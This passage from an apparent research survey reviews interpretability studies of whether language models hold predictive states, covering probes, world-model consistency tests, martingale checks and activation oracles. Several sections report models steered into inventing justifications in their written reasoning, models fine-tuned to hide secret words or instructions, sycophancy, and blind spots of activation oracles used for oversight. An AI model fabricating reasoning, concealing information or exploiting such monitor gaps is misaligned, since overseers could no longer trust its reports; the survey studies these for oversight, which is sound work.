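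*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applied the Future Lens method to the choice between "a" and "an" in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In late layers, the noun was among the top five guesses of the method's map about 90% of the time, far more often than for words after randomly chosen tokens. Kim and Lee then found a direction in the activations that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It classified "hour" and "university" correctly, so it tracks sound rather than spelling. They ran the map backwards to find the matching direction at the point where the model chooses the article. Moving the activations along that direction flipped 84–90% of the choices.

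Kim and Lee conclude that the models predict the noun and choose the article to match it. But the map may rely on the article instead, because by the late layers the model has largely chosen one, and "an" indicates that the noun starts with a vowel sound. In that case, running the map backwards would lead to the article, not the noun. The tests that froze other features make the prediction explanation more plausible, but they used different models. Kim and Lee also kept only cases in which the model's top choices for both article and noun were right, so their 90% doesn't conflict with the small Qwen models' failures.

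### Paths the model does not take

A full predictive state for a model's own text would cover every continuation the model might still write. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for information about continuations the model could have written but didn't.

Instead of training probes, they trained a separate network to compress each set of activations into one code from a fixed list, without telling it what to look for. Then they counted how often the codes for two sets occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

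I(A; B) = the sum, over all pairs of codes a and b, of p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

This measure is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows as one code reveals more about the other. The compression discards a lot of information, so the values are meaningful only when compared with each other.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the measure to small transformers they had trained from scratch on each task. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the information in the prompt's activations about the model's later decisions fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The information did not fade in the same way in the second task, which was to find a path between two points given a shuffled list of connections. On short paths, the prompt's activations revealed more about the second point along the way than about the first, although the model writes the first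 one earlier. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, so how far ahead a model encodes its output depends on the task.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems that the model solved, the prompt's activations revealed more about the correct path it didn't take than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones, where the model was also less accurate (60% compared with 92%). In models trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratio was 6.29 on short paths and 1.82 on long ones.

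*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why such results don't establish that the model considered both paths and picked one. One problem is that when there are only two options, a decoder that can tell which one the model chose can identify the other by elimination, without finding any trace of it. Sion ran an experiment that ruled out both elimination and clues from the way the model represented the options. The decoder identified the relevant unchosen option 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Sion doesn't treat this as proof that the model represents no alternatives, since the decoder may have missed them.

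Elimination can't explain the path-finding ratios, because removing the chosen path leaves two others, and the activations still favour the correct one. But Sion points out that a network may reveal valid alternatives simply because it encodes how its environment is connected. A street map likewise shows the route a driver didn't take, without having considered it. The ratios therefore show that the network separates paths that reach the goal from one that doesn't, but not that it ever compared the two correct paths.

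### Decisions before the visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people who oversee them would like to assume that the model makes its decision while writing that text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, when they had to choose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service.

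In one study, linear probes used activations from just before the first reasoning token to predict whether a model would end up calling a tool. A probe's score measured how reliably it ranked cases with a call above cases without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored above 0.90 for each of two models on each of two sets of problems. Scores dropped early in the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. The early and late probes agreed on the decision more than 80% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the reasoning or chance in the sampling may have changed the outcome.

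An early probe might be detecting what the prompt contains rather than a plan to call a tool. Whether the model calls a tool depends largely on whether the prompt offers a suitable one, so the probe could score just as well if the model encoded only that such a tool was available.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore steered the models along the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. At the highest strength, this flipped between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the problems and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices. When the choice flipped, on average the reasoning was 1.05 to 2.02 times as long as before.

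The reasoning often contained a made-up justification for the new choice. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how the responses had changed. On one set of problems, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

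This result shows that the direction affects the decision and that written reasoning can hide an outside influence, but not that the decision comes before the reasoning. The researchers calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The vector could therefore have affected the decision at any point during the reasoning. Adding it only before the first reasoning token would be a better test.

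### How models treat their own text

A language model first learns from text that other people wrote, so its predictions don't affect what comes next. Post-training changes this for assistants, which then read their own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that post-trained models respond differently to text they wrote themselves.

Their main measure is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

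H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 0.02 is about what results from giving one token a probability of 99.7%, while 1.74 is like an even choice between five or six tokens.

These two kinds of text differ in format as well as author, since only one is in chat format. In a fairer comparison, five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect isn't just due to one model writing unusually predictable text. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and the others was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The version of Llama without post-training showed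 no such gap.

A model doesn't need to recognize its own style for this to happen. The surprise of a token, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, whereas another writer's tokens are usually more surprising than that. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the entropy after a new token, H′, approximately follows

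(H′ − H) / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

where a is a sensitivity that was similar in all the conditions they tested. More surprise than expected therefore raises the entropy of the next prediction. The constant β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat format, where entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

The activations contain information about both surprise and entropy, but only the surprise signal has much causal effect on the model's entropy. Steering towards activations typical of high surprise raised the entropy, and steering towards those typical of low surprise reduced it. Steering towards activations typical of entropies spanning a 0.93-nat range changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text.

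Post-training also narrows what a model will write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave models open-ended requests, such as "think of a food and explain why it is interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. In all eight domains, the post-trained model kept to far fewer topics than the base model did. They describe this as settling the topic before the first token. The sampling alone shows only that the prompt largely determines the topic. As Parity illustrates, this doesn't mean that the model already encodes it.

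More direct evidence comes from prefilling, which means writing the first few words of a reply for the model. The researchers started the reply with "Haggis is", once after a request to describe haggis and once after the open request about food. The post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the reply after the open request, and the same happened in every domain. The base model showed the reverse. The post-trained model's result is consistent with it having already encoded a different topic, but the unexpected words could also have raised the entropy without any separate record of that topic.

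To look for such a record, they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled its reply. Before it gave its verdict, they replaced what attention could read at the positions of the user's message with the equivalent from another request. When the model had chosen its topic freely, swapping in the request about haggis could make it report a prefill. When someone had prefilled the reply, swapping in a request that matched the prefilled topic suppressed the correct report in all five domains tested.

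The information stored at those positions therefore affects the model's verdict. The part of the change along the entropy and surprise directions did not affect the verdict, so the model's explicit judgement uses a different mechanism from the one that changes its entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intended topic, but it could also be the user's request. The swap makes it look as if the user had asked for haggis, so a reply about pizza would seem out of place whatever the model had intended.

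Comparing activations, they found that the directions that encode surprise and entropy when the model reads its own replies are nearly perpendicular to those it uses for other text. This remained true when they kept the model and chat format the same and replaced only the assistant's replies with another model's. A probe for either quantity that works well on web text or another model's transcripts may therefore fail when the model reads its own replies.

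## Do a model's predictions fit together as one state's would?

Some checks need only a network's outputs, not the activations that a probe requires. They work because predicting from a predictive state limits which combinations of predictions are possible. In the Zero-One-Random process, an observer who has seen 01 and one who has seen 101 both know that the random bit comes next, so both must assign the same probability to any given continuation. If a model allows a continuation after one of these histories and rules it out after the other, it is not predicting from the state of that process.

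Predictions must also be consistent over time. If an observer will be more confident of something tomorrow, on average over everything that might happen in between, they should already be more confident of it today.

### Same state, same futures

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for whether a model allows the same futures after histories that lead to the same state. The test applies to any source that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, and in each state some tokens are legal. Each legal token leads to one next state. The automaton has no probabilities, so a future is either legal or illegal.

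Suppose a ladder has four rungs, and the tokens U and D mean a step up and a step down. U is illegal on rung 4 and D is illegal on rung 1, but both are legal on rungs 2 and 3, so those two rungs can't be distinguished by which next tokens are legal. They can be distinguished by a two-token sequence, because UU is legal from rung 2 but not from rung 3. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which defines a state by its futures as causal states do, guarantees that any two states in the smallest automaton for a source have a sequence that distinguishes them.

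Vafa and colleagues call the sequences that are legal from both states the interior. The boundary is the set of sequences that are legal from one state but become illegal from the other only at the last token. For rungs 2 and 3, U and DU are in the interior, while UU and DUUU are in the boundary.

Their compression metric takes two histories that lead to the same state. For example, someone who starts on rung 2 is back there after either UD or DU. A model that accepts UU after one of these histories but not the other makes a compression error. The distinction metric takes histories that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct.

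A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a sequence as accepted if each of its tokens gets a probability above 1%. To test compression on a pair of histories, they sample 30 continuations after one and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if a single token is rejected. This test is strict, because if each continuation independently had a 2% chance of failing, 45% of pairs would fail.

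A model can pass either metric while failing the other. A model that always gives U and D even odds never makes a compression error, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. On a ladder with a thousand rungs, its next move would almost always be legal even though it doesn't keep track of anything.

### Taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the origin and destination, followed by a compass direction for each move. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three models did very well on the usual measures. Their top choice was a legal move nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

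They also tested two models from a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. One model was trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. The models nearly always chose legal moves, and probes could read the position of the pieces from their activations. The study became a standard example of a network learning about a world from sequences alone. The two models scored similarly on legal moves and on the board-state probe, but very differently on the new metrics.

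| Model's training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, artificial games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1.00 throughout. The random-walk taxi model scores 1.00 on compression when the continuations are one move long but 0.50 when they are full length, so checking only the next token would have missed the problem.

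Models that scored better on the metrics also handled unexpected moves better. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-route model and stayed at 99% for the random-walk model. The same change cut the share of valid games from 100% to 66% for the Othello model trained on championship games. The Othello model trained on artificial games stayed at 96% or above even when half its moves were replaced.

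Vafa and colleagues conclude that the taxi models were far from recovering the street map. But some of the low scores may reflect the choice of automaton, which describes only what is legal, not what people in the training data tend to do. Two players who reach the same Othello board through different openings may differ in skill or style. A perfect predictor of championship games could therefore give a move 2% after one opening and 0.5% after the other, and fail the compression test. The models trained on random walks and artificial games did best. Those data contain no clues about a player, so the random-walk model's score of 0.50 is the failure that most needs explaining.

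These scores come from older models. The taxi models used the GPT-2 architecture, and the strongest general language model in the study was GPT-4. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle about how three people were seated, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Given two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the shortest-route data to predict more than one token ahead. Their best version was trained to predict eight tokens at once and to match its own later internal vectors. The probe decoded the intersection more accurately, rising from 93% to 97%, but the predictions fit together only slightly better, with compression rising from 0.11 to 0.14.

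### Today's prediction and tomorrow's

A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. An ideal observer's probability for any fixed event has this property. The observer may become more or less confident, but can't know in advance which.

A language model's predictions automatically fit together in one sense, because the probability it gives to the tenth token from now is by definition an average over everything it might write before then. So a useful check has to compare predictions that the model makes separately.

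Coin flips offer such a comparison because their order carries no information. After a history h, the next flip and the one after it should have the same probability of heads:

P(heads next | h) = Σ P(x | h) P(heads next | h, x)

where the sum runs over the two possible results x of the next flip. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of the coin's bias and sees three heads and one tail. The standard estimate adds one to each count, which gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. Another head would raise this to 5/7 (0.714), and a tail would lower it to 4/7 (0.571). The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.667 × 0.714 + 0.333 × 0.571 = 0.667, as it should be.

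Suppose a model also starts at 0.667 but moves to 0.80 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. Weighted by the model's own chances of a head and a tail, these two predictions average 0.733. The model therefore gives heads a higher chance on the flip after next than on the next flip, though nothing distinguishes the two flips.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced this test for language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* To show why it matters, they imagine a company that has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the property fails, the model's prediction for a patient can depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results.

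Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 flips of a simulated coin and had them continue the sequence. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. They conclude that these models do not learn from their context in a Bayesian way.

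They also explain why long sequences are an unfair test. If a model has a small chance p of slipping at each step, its chance of slipping at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 1%, that is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. Drift in a long sequence may therefore come from occasional errors in a process that is otherwise close to Bayesian. Violations over shorter sequences are better evidence that the process is not close to Bayesian.

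#### Beliefs during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to models that reason in writing. If the reasoning responds to evidence, the starting belief shouldn't predict which way the belief will move. They fitted

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

over many questions and called M the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive score means that high starting beliefs tend to move up relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

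They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept research papers. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning and three types of system prompt, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. A score of 0.10 means that at each step of reasoning, a belief that starts at 0.8 will on average move 0.05 further upwards than one that starts at 0.3.

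Asking models to think critically hardly helped, reducing the average score from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the scores on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero. Forecasts also tended to be less accurate where the score was further from zero.

The "beliefs" in this study are another language model's ratings of how confident the reasoning sounded. Random errors in those ratings can't explain the positive scores, because an error that makes the starting belief look too high also makes the change look too small, which lowers the score. But cautious writing could explain the positive scores. If a model's reasoning is rated 0.6 at the start because it hedges, and 0.8 at the end, the ratings have risen predictably. Yet the model's belief may not have changed if it would have answered 0.8 when asked directly at the start.

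#### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, needed no judge because they used multiple-choice questions, where the model's probability for each option can be read directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. No new evidence arrives, so the average probabilities should stay the same. In their example, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

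The drift was smaller when the prompt included a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question separately. Fine-tuning the model to make its predictions for early answers match its predictions for later ones also reduced the drift. Combining the two changes reduced it most.

The settled probabilities were sometimes worse. On a test of common sense, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it answered once but 50% when taken from the long run of answers without seeds. Five seeds restored it to 78%. The seeds also improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on two of the three question sets but worsened it on the third.

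Passing this test is also weak evidence of a belief about the question. A model could pass while ignoring the question if it gave each option a probability equal to its share of the earlier answers. If six of ten answers were B, it would give B a probability of 0.6. Its expected probability for B after one more answer would be 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is also 0.6. This model satisfies the martingale property exactly, but the probabilities it settles on depend on chance in its first few answers. Seeds might reduce drift partly because they give the model something to copy.

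### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach is to ask a model many questions about the same unknown. If the answers all come from one state, some of them should predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with three unknowns: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result.

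They used 500 cases of each kind and 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no question they fitted

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

with α and β the same for every case and β positive, so that a higher belief always makes a "yes" more likely. They could then infer z for a new case from some of the answers and predict the others.

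This worked well for the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. When two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also predicted answers for question types and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it.

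Smolin and Wilder also compared wordings that should lead to the same decision. Telling a model to act if the probability is above one third is equivalent to telling it that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or to offering it a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models acted at different values of z depending on the wording, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a favourable bet on it. Smolin and Wilder point out that the model could still have a single belief, since it may be converting the same number into answers on inconsistent scales. The effect was mostly absent in the strongest model they examined.

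The probability estimates also depended on what the model had just written. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each case several times and gave several estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. A belief state or a predictive state would be expected to vary in this way, because each is specific to a history rather than fixed by the model's weights alone.

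These results make it reasonable to say that a capable model has a degree of belief about a yes-or-no question, but they don't show that it stores one. A model could calculate a patient's risk from age and diabetes each time it is asked and still answer consistently. A predictive state also has to cover many different tests, and one number per case can't show whether the model's predictions about different events fit together.

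### No state, or a state the output does not use?

A model that fails one of these checks may have no single state behind its predictions, or it may have one that its output doesn't use consistently. Looking inside the network can help tell which. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this for the random-walk taxi model.

They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position. For 99.6% of intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to indicate a different intersection near the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that led to the goal from the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model therefore represents the taxi's position and uses that representation to choose moves.

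Next they examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. Both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, in the continuations. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its residual stream. When the goal is still far away late in a ride, which is very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and a wrong intersection can become the most active.

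To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the goal. Compression was 0.98 when the goal was up to four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. They could still decode the shared intersection in 419 of 420 cases. Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised the compression score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69. That supports their explanation, but about two thirds of the failures remained.

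In the two models trained on shortest routes, by contrast, the same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections, and edits to the position worked reliably for similarly few. Vafa and colleagues' trained probes had read the position from such models over 90% of the time, so the information is there in some form. But there is little sign that the models choose their moves using a consistent pattern for each intersection, so "no single state" remains a plausible reading for them.

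The two readings therefore lead to different predictions. If a state exists but the output uses it unreliably, histories that should be equivalent will have similar activations where they meet, errors will grow with the length or difficulty of the continuation, and strengthening the state will reduce them. If there is no single state, the activations should already differ where the histories meet, and even short continuations can conflict. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the network's neurons, which is one way to measure the similarity. Its compression score is the number of neurons active for both histories divided by the number active for either.

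A similar experiment could explain the drift in coin flips. Researchers can decode a model's estimate of a distribution from its activations, so they could track its estimate of the coin's bias as the model continues the sequence. If the estimate drifts along with the output, the state is changing without evidence. If only the output drifts, the problem is in how the model turns the state into predictions.

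## How can a model's expectations be read out?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a job application, and the assistant deletes a paragraph about the user's volunteer work. Does the model expect the user to object? Like many expectations that matter for oversight, this one is about a future event that depends on someone other than the model and could be worded in countless ways. Researchers use five main methods to look for such expectations.

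| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling replies | Many runs, and a rule for what counts as an objection | A probability with a known sampling error | Long samples also reflect what the model itself does next |
| Probing | Activations with labels | A probability for one fixed question | The probe may work out the answer itself |
| Decoding into language | A second model that describes activations | Words, in reply to almost any question | Wrong guesses read as fluently as right ones |
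| Asking the model | A prompt | Words | The answer may not come from the state behind the behaviour |
| Training for readability | Control over the model's training | A state or a role designed for reading | Training may change the expectation itself |

### Sampling the reply

A network's outputs give the exact probability of any particular reply. By the chain rule,

P(x₁x₂…xₙ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | h, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

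If a model assigns the three tokens of "Put it back" probabilities of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.5, it assigns a probability of 0.002 to the user's reply starting this way. One pass over the text gives all three numbers, without sampling error.

But the user might object in other words, such as "Where did my volunteering go?" *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that the probability of one wording is only part of the probability of an answer. Nobody can list every possible objection and add up the probabilities, so the practical alternative is to sample rollouts of the user's reply and count how many contain an objection.

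If the true probability is p, the share of objections among N independent rollouts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.05 and N = 400, the standard error is about 0.011, so the estimate will usually fall between 3% and 7%. Halving the error takes 1,600 rollouts. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the user objects once in a thousand times, 400 rollouts have a 67% chance of containing no objection, and finding none supports only the conclusion that the probability is below about 0.75%.

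Adding more rollouts doesn't correct errors in classifying the replies. Suppose 5% of replies are objections, and the classifier misses a tenth of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other replies. As rollouts are added, the measured rate will settle at 6.4% instead of 5%. The rollouts must also use the model's unaltered probabilities, because the common practice of favouring likely tokens makes rare outcomes look rarer.

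Longer rollouts mix the model's expectations about the world with its own choices. Suppose the user objects in 40% of rollouts when the assistant leaves the letter alone. If in three quarters of rollouts the assistant restores the paragraph before the user can complain, only 10% of all rollouts contain an objection. Someone who saw only the 10% might conclude that the model expects the user to care little about the paragraph. Stopping each rollout after the user's next message avoids the problem here, because the assistant has no chance to act. For later events, the investigator has to hold the assistant's actions fixed.

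Rollouts also can't show when an expectation forms. In the Parity task, the model didn't have the answer until it had finished counting. Similarly, a model may not work out how this user will react until it starts writing the user's reply. The rollouts would then show a prediction that played no part in the decision to delete the paragraph.

### Choosing labels for a probe

A researcher can use a probe to look for the expectation at the moment of the deletion. The probe's label could be a hidden state, such as whether the user cares about the volunteer work, or a future event, such as whether the user objects.

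What a user cares about is a hidden state, which is hard to label. Annotators would have to guess it, and the probe would learn to predict their guesses. Whether the user will object is a future event, and old conversations already contain the label for it in the user's next message. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi note that observations alone can identify a process's predictive states but generally not its hidden states.

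These yes-or-no labels are enough to train a probe that outputs probabilities. If 100 conversations have nearly the same activations and 30 of them end in an objection, the probe minimizes its average squared error by outputting 0.3. The labels don't depend on how the objection is worded, which helps because exact words can be decoded only a short way ahead.

However, a probe trained on recorded replies estimates how real users behave, given what the activations contain. This can differ from what the model expects. Suppose the activations show that the application is for a job at a charity, and that 60% of real users in this position object, but only 10% of the model's rollouts contain an objection. A probe trained on real replies should output 0.6, while one trained on rollouts should output 0.1, which is the model's expectation. Rollouts are therefore better labels for reading out what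 the model expects, although generating them takes more work than using existing records.

#### Is the probe reading or computing?

The user may have written earlier, "Don't lose anything important." A probe trained to predict objections could learn that such phrases precede them and score well even if the model had never made the connection. The most direct control is to train the same kind of probe on the input embeddings, before the network has processed them. If that probe does as well, the original score is not evidence of what the network has computed.

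*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how much this control can change a conclusion. An earlier study sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. Given some labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had access to its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that linear probes on the averaged input embeddings predicted the group at least as well as the model did, so the words alone were enough to do the task.

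The shuffling control from the Mess3 experiment is useful here too. If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance on new conversations, the training and test data probably overlap. The probe's score on the training conversations shows how much it can memorize.

How an investigator splits the data into training and test sets also matters. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model to keep different words secret, and a probe identified the secret word almost perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. Because activations from the same copies appeared in both sets, they caution that the probe may have identified the copy rather than the word. In the job-application example, all of one user's conversations should go in the same set, or the probe may learn which users complain a lot.

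A probe should also beat one trained on the activations of an untrained network and one that sees only the last few tokens. The probes on the four-state HMM failed to do this. If a probe passes all these tests, the network has computed some of what the probe reads out. We still need an intervention to establish whether the model uses it.

### Translating activations into words

A probe answers only the question it was built for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with some additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Will the user object?", and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own vector, h, at each placeholder:

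h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is as long as the oracle's own and takes only its direction from the target.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations. This prediction task needs no human labels, and training the oracle to predict the tokens that come after amounts to training it to report a predictive state. Including the task improved most results even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

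The main tests used models that Karvonen and colleagues or others had fine-tuned to hide something. When a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that uses the network's internals. It identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In another test, the target had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle had to state those facts from the target's activations on a prompt that gave only a name. Its answers were correct about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These tasks are hard because the answers never appear in the text, but an overseer could not rely on a single answer from such an oracle.

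The text in the job-application example contains plenty of clues, which creates a different problem. The oracle could reconstruct the conversation from the activations and make its own guess about the user. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer might be right, but it would be the oracle's prediction rather than the target's.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make this shortcut less useful. They split reasoning written by the target model in two and had another model write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older conversational data with these questions raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.31, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Replacing web text with the target's own text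 in the token-prediction task raised the score only to 0.27. They had expected this change to help because predicting the rest of a web page may require only the earlier text, not information about the model's internal state. Their full set of changes raised the score to 0.44.

#### How far to trust an oracle's answer

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often answer even when they have little basis for an answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to attach a confidence to an answer, using four oracles and models that hid one of 20 words. The simplest uses the probability the oracle assigned to its answer. Another samples 20 answers and measures how often they agree. A third prompts the oracle to write its confidence as a number, and a fourth compares the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The fifth, forced choice, compares the probabilities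 of the 20 candidate words instead of having the oracle write an answer.

The table gives the range over the four oracles. AUROC measures how reliably the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
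| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

Free answers often failed because the oracle wrote a generic word like "secret" or "password". Forced choice excludes those generic words, and with it the oracle found the right word on some of the same samples. The written number was uninformative, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

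"Will the user object?" has only two possible answers, so forced choice can be used, but the cut-off between yes and no must be chosen carefully. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on the Qwen models tend to say "No" to everything. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was only 50% accurate, the same as chance, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was being sycophantic. A few conversations with known answers would help to set the cut-off.

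An oracle can be well calibrated in this sense without giving the model's own probability. Suppose the model gives an objection a probability of 0.3. An ideal oracle would be certain of that number. But if a real oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3, the uncertainty could be the model's or the oracle's.

#### Blind spots and invented details

Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles were worse at reading their secret-keeping models when trained on activations from the same model they would inspect. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. The effect was weaker in models that had learned to refuse direct questions about the secret.

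Probes could still find the secret word in the failing oracles' activations, so the information did reach them. Removing the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most. A possible explanation is that the secret was present in all the training activations but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it as background. If so, an oracle trained on a complaints-desk assistant that always expects objections might learn to ignore that expectation. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the activations.

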